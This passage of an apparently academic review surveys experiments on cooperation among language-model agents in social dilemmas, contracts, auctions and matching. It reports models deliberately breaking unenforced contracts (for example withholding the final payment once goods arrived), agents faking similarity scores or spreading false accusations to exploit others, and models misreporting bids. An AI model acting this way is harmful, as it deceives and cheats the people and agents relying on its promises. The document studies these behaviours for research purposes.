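The theory predicts behavior less well with three players. In the three-player public goods game, a contributor gets back 0.5 points from its own contribution and expects another 0.5*b* from each of the other two. Contributing is worthwhile if 0.5 × (1 + 2*b*) ≥ 1, so the threshold is again 1/2. Yet Claude never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time. Only Gemini contributed often at scores of 60% or more. The models may have focused on the chance that both other players would follow them, which is only 25% when *b* is 1/2.

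Wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a selfish agent should respond to similarity at all. Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what it causes. Neither player's move affects the other's, so defection dominates. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what it can expect if it takes that action. If the other player usually decides the same way, choosing to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

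The models' written reasoning contains both kinds of argument. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reasoned that defection dominates, that the other player reasons the same way, and that both players will therefore defect. This may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation collapsed at high scores. If defection already seems correct to a model, a more similar partner seems more certain to defect.

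Claude reasoned differently in its evidential replies. In one reply, at a similarity score of 80%, it calculated an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting. This assumes that a partner who doesn't match Claude's move makes the opposite one. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff only when the score is above 75%, and 80% was the lowest such score in the experiment. Most models that reasoned evidentially assumed instead that a partner who doesn't match them defects regardless of their move. Cooperating then earns an expected 2 points times the score, and defecting always earns 1 point, so the threshold is 50%.

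An evidential reasoner would reply to GPT-5.4 mini that two identical players who conclude "cooperate" earn 2 points each, while two who conclude "defect" earn 1 each. A causal reasoner would respond that a player can't control what the other concludes, so defecting still earns more. Kundu and colleagues present their equilibrium as a description of how models behave and leave open whether a rational agent should behave that way. But they argue that the evidential view is stronger for AI agents than for people, because two agents may run the same model.

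Concern for the other player doesn't seem to explain the cooperation. When a language model classified the models' written reasoning, their own payoff was an important consideration in every setting, while the group's total payoff was mostly absent. Like the rationales in the repeated games, this reasoning shows how the models justified their moves, but it may not show what caused them.

Agents may also infer similarity without being given a score. In the theory of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as everyone else's, so its beliefs about another player's current move can depend on its own move. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to language-model agents that inferred similarity from records of play. The agents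 consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Such records also show how the partner behaves in games, whereas Kundu and colleagues deliberately gave their agents only the score.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A score justifies evidential cooperation only if it helps predict the other player's move in this game. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score came from. The sources included expert-level academic questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and a questionnaire about interests, with items such as how much the model would like to drive a bus. The prompt also asked the models to think hard about how relevant the source was.

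The source of the similarity score made little difference. Models cooperated at only slightly lower scores when the source was questions about decision theory or results from the same kind of game than with most other sources. When the prompt named a source, Claude's cooperation no longer collapsed at scores near 100%, so the collapse may depend on the exact wording of the first prompt.

The researchers also used scores based on coin tosses and die rolls. They told the agents that an outside process had produced the results and that the agents' answers didn't affect the score. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as this meaningless score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

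People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

Models also overrate their likeness to others. The researchers gave the five models 150 questions from each of four tests and calculated how often their answers matched. They also asked each model to judge its similarity to another from that model's answers and explanations, without showing it its own answers. Finally, the models played each other with one of the two scores. The table gives the average payoff per player, where 1 means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated:

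| Test | Score from matching answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the academic questions rarely matched, so the calculated scores led to almost universal defection. But the models judged themselves to be similar, and those judgements led to much more cooperation. Seeing each other's explanations seems to have raised the models' similarity ratings, because they gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers.

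The best of these averages are close to what Tewolde and colleagues' agents achieved with mediators. However, an average of 1.5 can also result from one player earning 3 by exploiting another who earns nothing.

### How a defector could use a high score

GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score in the first experiment, while Gemini 3 Flash always cooperated once the score was high enough. If both received a score of 90%, GPT would earn 3 points and Gemini none. GPT wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because Gemini would cooperate based on the score alone.

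A deliberate defector could copy another agent's answers on a personality or ethics test, or write explanations that sound familiar, and still defect in the real game. It could also report a false similarity score if nobody verifies it. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists tests with manipulable inputs among the next steps for research on cooperation mechanisms.

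If every player in a population has a high similarity score, players who trust the score are like unconditional cooperators in a single-round game. Defectors earn one point more than these players, so selection would make defectors more common. Once fewer than half the players cooperate, those who trust the score earn less than the 1 point they would get if everyone defected.

The 2022 theory avoids this problem because a player who switches to a more selfish policy also changes the score that the other player sees. A score from a personality test stays the same if an agent can keep its answers and change only its move. To deter defection, the score would have to measure how the agents make the actual decision, and someone other than the agents would have to guarantee it.

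## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

A similarity score changes what the players know but not the rules of the game. Designers can also change the rules, for instance by letting agents meet again or by enforcing their agreements. Such a change is a cooperation mechanism if it makes cooperation an equilibrium without changing what the players want. Most researchers test one mechanism at a time and choose different models and games, so their results are hard to compare. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested several mechanisms on the same models and games.

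### Six players and four dilemmas

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B, and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under most mechanisms, they played in every possible combination, and they made more than 50,000 decisions in total. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

Two of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game with the payoffs given at the start. The other two were:

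- **The Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who both name 5 get 5 points each, but a player who switches to 4 gets 6. If both then name 4, a player can gain by switching to 3, and the same reasoning continues down to 2.
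- **The Trust Game.** The first player has already invested 1 point with the second and decides whether to invest another 4. The second player's business quadruples the investment, and the second player decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10 points. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20. Keeping everything always earns the second player more, so the first has no reason to invest, and both end up with 4.

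Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models without reasoning may defect because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

### A mediator that cooperates only for pairs

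A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can read. In *CoopEval*, each agent first proposes a mediator. The agents then vote, approving as many proposals as they like, and the program picks one of those with the most approvals. Finally, each agent chooses to cooperate, defect or delegate.

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the row player earns:

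| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **You delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than the other two choices, because the mediator defects whenever the other player doesn't delegate. Delegating earns more when the other player delegates too.

This protection disappears if the mediator cooperates even for a player who delegates alone, as it does in a sample prompt in the paper. A defector then earns 3 points against a delegator, who gets nothing. The agents usually proposed better plans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, delegation by both players was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89% of the proposals. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's proposals especially tended to fail.

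### A contract that makes defectors pay

A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. The agents propose contracts and vote on them in the same way, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it. A program then makes the payments. Suppose the contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
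| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **You defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both players defect, their payments cancel out. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, so cooperation strictly dominates.

A smaller payment can be enough. Suppose a defector pays a cooperator *x* points. Against a cooperator, a player then earns 3 − *x* by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player earns *x* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if *x* is greater than 1, the amount a player would gain by defecting if there were no payment.

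### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation. Their theorem applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium and some other outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. Under mediation or contracts, there is an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of the better outcome. The same is true under repetition if the chance of another round is high enough, and under reputation if, in addition, players can see the full history, including how their partners' earlier partners behaved.

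These equilibria are subgame perfect, which means that no player would gain by deviating at any point, even after someone has broken the pattern. The threats that sustain them are therefore credible. The proofs all use a version of grim trigger. With a mediator, for example, every player proposes the plan described above, votes only for that plan and delegates only if it wins. If any other plan wins, everyone defects.

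The theorem doesn't exclude bad equilibria, and universal defection remains one under every mechanism. Signing a contract that nobody else will sign changes nothing, and a player who is the only one to delegate to the mediator above earns 1 point, the same as for defecting. We therefore can't determine from the theory which mechanism will work best with real agents.

The theorem also covers any outcome that all the players prefer, whether or not it is good for anyone else. For example, two sellers could use the same mechanisms to keep prices high.

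### The scores

The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The table gives the average score in each game, the overall average, and the overall score after replicator dynamics:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
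| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

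Contracts led mainly because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78, mediation 0.77 and repetition 0.67. Repetition did best in the Trust Game but much worse in the public goods game, where, as in the fishery, an agent can't punish a single player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma.

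Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was dominant and still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were easier to use, and once players had signed one, their written reasoning about what to do was simpler than under any other mechanism.

When a model cooperated under one of these mechanisms, its written reasoning was mostly about its own payoff and what the other players would rationally do. The agents had the same selfish goal throughout, so the mechanisms seem to have worked as intended, by making it in each agent's interest to cooperate.

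Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated successfully with each other, and the remaining population cooperated almost completely. Some models did well only at the start. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest as the mix of models changed.

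These simulations select among six fixed models, none of which was built to exploit a mechanism. High scores after selection therefore show that the mechanisms reward cooperation among these models, but a model built to exploit a mechanism might still do well.

Tewolde also warns that the study compares only one or two particular implementations of each type of mechanism. The voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracts a great deal, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Agents in the reputation games had no similar way to agree on a rule. The comparison did not include other types of mechanism, such as the similarity scores discussed above.

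### Why more history didn't help reputation

In the reputation games, agents played a randomly chosen partner each round. In the simpler version, they saw the partner's recent games. In the richer version, they also saw the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, and of those players' earlier partners.

In theory, the extra history helps agents distinguish punishment from exploitation. Suppose A defects against B, and C later defects against A to punish it. When D then meets C, D can see that C defected, but only the richer record shows that A defected first. Without that information, D may punish C for punishing A, which would leave C worse off for enforcing cooperation.

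The agents made little use of this advantage. Their written reasoning in the reputation games expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde suggests that the additional records became clutter. One history from the richer version, printed in the paper, nests games inside other games several levels deep, and many of its entries repeat each other.

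The agents also failed to reward good behaviour. They usually defected against partners that had just defected, which is what a reputation system needs, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A selfish agent has no reason to build a good record if it doesn't lead to better treatment.

The evidence that more history hurts is weaker than the evidence that reputation did worse than the other mechanisms. Almost two thirds of the gap between the two versions comes from the Trust Game. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of history length and continuation probability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the version with more history did better in two of them.

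### Gossip between strangers

Reputation can work much better when agents describe each other's behaviour in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents played a donation game in which one agent, the donor, could give up an amount *c* so that another received a larger amount *b*. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and no two agents met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour. Instead, the recipient posted a public message about what the donor had done, using one of five tones to show how strongly it approved or disapproved.

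A donor that gives loses *c* points now and, if other agents reward its good reputation, receives *b* points in the next round. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, giving is worthwhile when γ*b* ≥ *c*. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so *b* needed to be only slightly larger than *c*. As in *CoopEval*, universal defection was also an equilibrium.

Without messages, six of the eight models never gave anything, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time. With messages, every model gave more often, from 60% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. Defection is the only equilibrium when the game has a known last round. In that version, the reasoning models mostly kept defecting even with messages, while some of the other models cooperated.

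The researchers then replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when told that 1 was good and 0 bad, several models cooperated less than with full messages. This supports Tewolde's suggestion that the agents in *CoopEval* lacked a shared standard for judging each other. In a full message, the writer can report both what an agent did and whether the writer thinks it was acceptable.

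Public messages also let agents lie. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and gradually stopped giving to the attackers.

These results show that the low reputation scores in *CoopEval* don't apply to reputation in general, but not that gossip would have done better in the same setting. Zhu and colleagues used groups of copies of one model, while *CoopEval* mixed strong and weak models. Future rounds also counted for more in the donation game than in *CoopEval*, where the continuation probability was only 0.8.

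### Who loses when others score above 1

Contracts are the only mechanism under which some models scored above 1 on average. Gemini scored 1.138 without reasoning and 1.055 with it. Payments move points from one player to another and create no new ones, so these gains must have come from other players. The table shows the average points under contracts:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
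|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Everyone defects* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *Everyone cooperates* | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 2.00 | 1.64 | 5.33 | 10.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 2.00 | 1.61 | 4.78 | 10.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 4.39 | 8.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.72 | 1.78 | 3.44 | 6.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.89 | 0.85 | 4.53 | 8.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1.61 | 1.26 | 2.31 | 7.39 |

Very large payments make this kind of redistribution possible. In one sample contract, each cooperator receives 18 points from the other players and each defector pays them 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payments cancel out if both players cooperate, and each earns 2 points. But if one defects, the cooperator gets 0 + 18 + 3 = 21 points and the defector gets 3 − 21 = −18. A model that randomises, as GPT-4o often did, can therefore lose much more under this contract than in the original game.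 The 2-point contract also makes cooperation dominant, but a defector still earns 1 point.

Claude's result in the public goods game is harder to explain. It earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and note that this stopped hurting it once selection had reduced the number of occasional defectors. But a contract that gives points to cooperators and takes them from defectors never leaves a cooperator worse off. If Claude lost by being generous, it must have cooperated under contracts that rewarded defection. One of the sample contracts takes 2 points from players for cooperating and gives them 5 for defecting. However, the standard error of Claude's average is 0.62, so a few games with extreme payments may account for most of the loss.

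### When compliance is a choice

In *CoopEval*, an agent can't sign a contract and then refuse to pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it can. A customer and a catering company negotiate a contract in ordinary language, with prices, deliveries and a payment schedule. The contract runs for eleven weeks, with six payments alternating with five deliveries. Each side decides every week whether to do what it promised. In most versions, ingredient prices vary and some ingredients spoil or never arrive. No court or program enforces the contract, and the two sides never meet again.

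The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with high reasoning effort and an instruction to maximise their own utility. To separate compliance from skill at negotiating, they also gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and scripted partners. One partner kept the contract until the model broke it and then stopped dealing with the model. Another never paid or delivered anything. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first with the reliable partner, and how much it lost as a supplier to a customer that never paid:

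| Player | Broke the contract as customer | Broke the contract as supplier | Supplier's average loss to a non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% of games | 41.7% of games | $19.60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% | $0 |
| Scripted reliable partner | 0% | 2.8% | $0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld only the last payment. By then it had received all the goods, so the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return. The same problem arises in a repeated game with a known last round. The model complied in 83% of payment weeks before any defection by the supplier, which is equivalent to making five payments out of six. It earned $366 in utility on average, compared with $344 for the scripted customer.

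Claude Opus 5 broke contracts most often as a supplier. In one game, it stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients, reasoning that it would lose less by giving up those payments than by fulfilling the contract.

Some violations were mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and classified 93.6% of the customers' first violations as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. The other suppliers' first violations came from bad planning or misreading the terms. These percentages are rough because one model made the judgements in a single pass. But the models defected about as often when contracts became easier to fulfil, so difficulty can't be the main reason for the violations.

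The models were better at protecting themselves. When the partner broke the contract first, they broke it too in 89.5 to 100% of games, but some reacted slowly. GPT-5.6 Sol delivered nothing to a customer that had not paid, while Claude Opus 5 spent money on ingredients before it gave up.

Adding a sentence to the prompt could greatly reduce defection. The sentence told the models either not to break the contract first or that breaking it might lose them future contracts with the same partner. Defection rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the game still ended after eleven weeks. With both sentences, customers' earnings fell towards those of the scripted customer, and suppliers earned substantially less than the scripted supplier. An owner who wants profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out.

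### What enforcement adds

Even without enforcement, the models in this experiment kept the contract in 81 to 95% of weeks with the reliable partner. They had a selfish reason to do so as long as the partner could stop paying or delivering. Enforcement matters most when the partner can no longer retaliate, as after the last delivery. *CoopEval*'s contracts apply to a single round, so players can never retaliate against a broken promise, and only enforcement gives a selfish player a reason to keep one.

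*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares promises and enforced contracts in the same game. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares and pay one chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player starts with chips of only one of the two main colours. A player can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but can then refuse to pay. The six models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Llama 4 and Qwen3, failed to honour 32% of these promises on average. Rates ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, although some promises went unpaid because the player had no chips left.

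When the players could also agree on a list of squares to pay for, and a program enforced the agreement, their combined reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Most of the benefit went to the weaker players. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's reward hardly changed.

The form of the contract mattered as well. On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both finished in these shares of games:

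| Agreement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract enforced as code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language, enforced by a judge model | 46% |

Agents agreed to pay for about the same number of squares under both types of contract, usually too few to finish. With the code contract, they then made more of the additional trades they needed. With the ordinary-language contract, they more often treated the agreement as enough and refused to trade. If players misunderstand what an enforced contract covers, it can therefore leave both of them worse off than promises alone.

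A contract can work even with imperfect enforcement. Suppose the program collects the 2-point payment in the earlier contract only with probability *q*. A defector then pays 2*q* points on average, and cooperation still dominates if 2*q* is greater than 1, that is, if *q* is above 1/2. A larger payment would work with less reliable enforcement, but it would also increase the points lost to mistakes, as the 18-point contract shows.

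Enforcement also can't improve the terms of a contract. In the negotiations that Sajja and colleagues ran, 15.1% of the agreed contracts were not expected to benefit both sides, even if both complied. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached agreements that were good for both on average. A party that has accepted a bad deal can stop complying if nobody enforces it, but enforcement makes that party keep complying.

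## Auctions and matching: do agents report truthfully?

Auctions and admissions procedures depend on information that only the participants have, such as how much a buyer values an item or which school a student prefers. The organiser has to ask for this information, and participants may misreport it. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, participants can never gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, but they may still do so.

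An agent may report falsely because it misunderstands the rules, because it follows a habit such as bidding a little low, or because it expects to gain. These causes should produce different patterns. If the agent misunderstands the rules, explaining them better should reduce false reports. A habit should persist when the rules change. Deliberate misreporting should appear mainly where the agent can gain from it.

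### Second-price, first-price and clock auctions

In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one private bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to you. Your profit depends on your own bid and the highest bid from anyone else:

| Your bid | Highest other bid: $20 | Highest other bid: $27 | Highest other bid: $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
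| $25 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 (your true value) | $10 | $3 | $0 |
| $40 | $10 | $3 | −$5 |

Your bid determines whether you win, but the other bidders set the price. If the item is worth $30 to you, bidding less can only lose you an item you would have bought at a profit, and bidding more can only win you an item at a loss. Bidding $30 is therefore at least as good as any other bid in every column.

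In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidding $30 for an item worth $30 never earns anything. Suppose a bidder faces two others, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $49, and who each bid two thirds of their value. A bid of *b* beats one of them if that bidder's value is below 1.5*b*, so it beats both with probability (1.5*b*/49)².

| Your bid | Profit if you win | Chance of winning | Average profit |
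|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | 21% | $3.16 |
| $20 | $10 | 37% | $3.75 |
| $25 | $5 | 59% | $2.93 |
| $30 | $0 | 84% | $0 |

The best bid is $20, two thirds of your value, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all three bidders to bid two thirds of their values. With *n* bidders, the equilibrium bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the bidder's value. Bidding below your value in this auction is not dishonest, because a bid is only an offer to pay.

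An ascending clock auction uses the second-price rule in a different form. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left pays the price at which the second-to-last one left. If the item is worth $30 to you and the price is $20, leaving earns you nothing. If you stay until $30, you can't lose money and might win the item for less than it is worth to you. You can see this without thinking about anyone else's bid, and economists call a procedure with this property obviously strategy-proof.

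A bidder in a sealed-bid auction can't use this shortcut. The best result of bidding $25, winning at a price near zero, is better than the worst result of bidding $30, which is losing. To see that $30 is better, the bidder has to compare the two against each possible set of opposing bids.

### Language models and people in the same auctions

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people in seven auction settings. Each auction had three copies of one model, and each copy was prompted to maximise expected profit. Most published experiments don't include individual human bids, so the researchers reconstructed the bids from summary statistics.

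The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical bid on average, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In the last three rows, the bidders' values tended to be high or low together. A dash means there were fewer than 30 usable bids.

| Auction | People | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8% | 38.2% | 24.1% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
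| Second-price | 5.6% | 54.9% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 53.1% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | – | 5.7% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8% | – | – | 0.5% | 1.3% | – |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, and the clock format reduced their errors wherever there were enough data. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly in line with theory. It has no clock results because it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price.

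The direction of the errors differed more. In the human second-price experiment, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below. Among the models' bids that missed the bidder's value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude mostly bid too high, as people do.

In the first-price auction, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid more than the equilibrium amount, which is well below the true value. They seem to have lowered their bids too little in this auction, where bidding below value helps, while also bidding below value in the other auction, where it doesn't help. This would happen if a model bid slightly below its value under both rules.

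Truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction only if bidders know what the item is worth to them. If the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value, the winner has probably overestimated it. Even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors in this setting, deviating by 14.8% in second-price auctions and 30.2% in first-price ones.

### Which explanations bring bids closer to value?

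In September 2026, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested what helps models that still make mistakes. They deliberately chose older models and gave each of three bidders a value between $0 and $49. The table shows the average difference between bid and value:

| Model | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
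| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The clock didn't reveal when other bidders dropped out, so the improvement didn't come from information about their values. The models with the largest errors improved the most.

The researchers then kept the sealed bid and changed only the text of the prompt. This table gives the average size of the error, ignoring its direction:

| Change to the prompt | Without it | With it |
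|---|---|---|
| Lay out both outcomes: win and pay the second-highest bid, or lose and pay nothing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| State that "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Say that all bidders are rational and all know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Ask for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Restate the rule as a "price to win" set by the others | $3.20 | $3.55 |
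| Ask what the other players will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tell the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two texts state the fact that makes truthful bidding safe, and both improved the models' bids. Asking the models to think about their opponents made their bids worse, because it drew attention to something that doesn't affect the best bid. The evidence for the two improvements is only moderately strong. Both were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but neither remained so at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for all twenty texts.

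### Habit and misunderstanding in the bidding plans

Each model wrote a short plan before it bid. When a model planned a specific amount, it almost always bid that amount, so most errors were already in the plan. The most common kind of plan would have suited a first-price auction. With a value of $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90.

GPT-4o used much the same strategy under three payment rules. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and with three bidders, each bidder bids twice their own value in equilibrium.

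| Payment rule | Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o's bid, as a share of value | Plans to bid below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Second-price | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 0.88 | 60% |

The best bid triples from the first row to the last while GPT-4o's bid hardly moves, which is strong evidence of habit. But habit and misunderstanding can overlap. GPT-4o's average error shrank from −$3.28 to −$0.86 when the prompt laid out both outcomes, so a clear explanation could largely override the habit.

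In other plans, the models clearly misunderstood the auction. Claude 3.5 Haiku called the second-price auction a first-price one in 19% of its plans under the standard prompt. Gemini valued the item at $44 but bid $43.90 to avoid "risking a loss", although a bid of $44 could not have caused one.

The plans are a poor guide to whether an explanation has improved the bids. None of the 600 plans written after the "IF you win" text repeated the text's point, yet the bids improved. Asking for the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed.

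Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard prompt, their bids differed from their true values by an average of 3 cents. But the "price to win" wording raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. The wording did not affect the two GPT models.

A small change in wording led Claude Sonnet 5 to misread the auction's rule. When it bid too low, it had usually calculated the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. It did so in 145 plans, most of them written under this wording. It normally bid truthfully, so a general habit of bidding low can't explain the error.

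None of these low bids could raise the bidder's profit, because a bidder acting alone can't do better than bid its value. (Bidders acting together can, as the next section explains.) A model may still have bid low because it misunderstood the rules and thought a lower bid would raise its profit.

### A good outcome can hide false bids

A small comparison shows that two models can respond very differently to the same strategy-proof rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Meta models. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid, with values of 40, 65 and 90. In the winning position, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once.

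The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the second-highest bidder bid its true value of 65, each of those bids earned the same profit of 25. Checking only who won would have shown no difference between the models.

Llama 3.1 8B's result of 1 in 30 understates how close its bids were to truthful, because even a bid of 89 counted as untruthful. Its bids averaged only 0.93 below its value, and some were above it, which looks more like imprecision than a steady habit of bidding low. The same values appeared in every auction, so Llama 4 Scout's perfect record shows only that it was reliable in that situation.

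Albayaydh and Zhao also found a bug that had made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful. Their program read the first number in each reply as the bid, so when the model numbered the steps of its reasoning, the program could record a step number instead, even if the model had bid truthfully. They changed the program to read the last number and reran the experiment.

### How a ranking can be false, and when that pays

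Matching procedures assign people to places without using prices. Students, for example, rank schools, and each school has a priority order for students. Suppose three students apply to three schools with one seat each:

| Student | True ranking | | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Y, Z | | X | Ana, Ben, Carl |
| Ben | X, Y, Z | | Y | Ben, Carl, Ana |
| Carl | Y, Z, X | | Z | Ana, Ben, Carl |

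The Boston mechanism, named after the city that once used it for its public schools, makes every acceptance final. If everyone ranks truthfully, it works like this:

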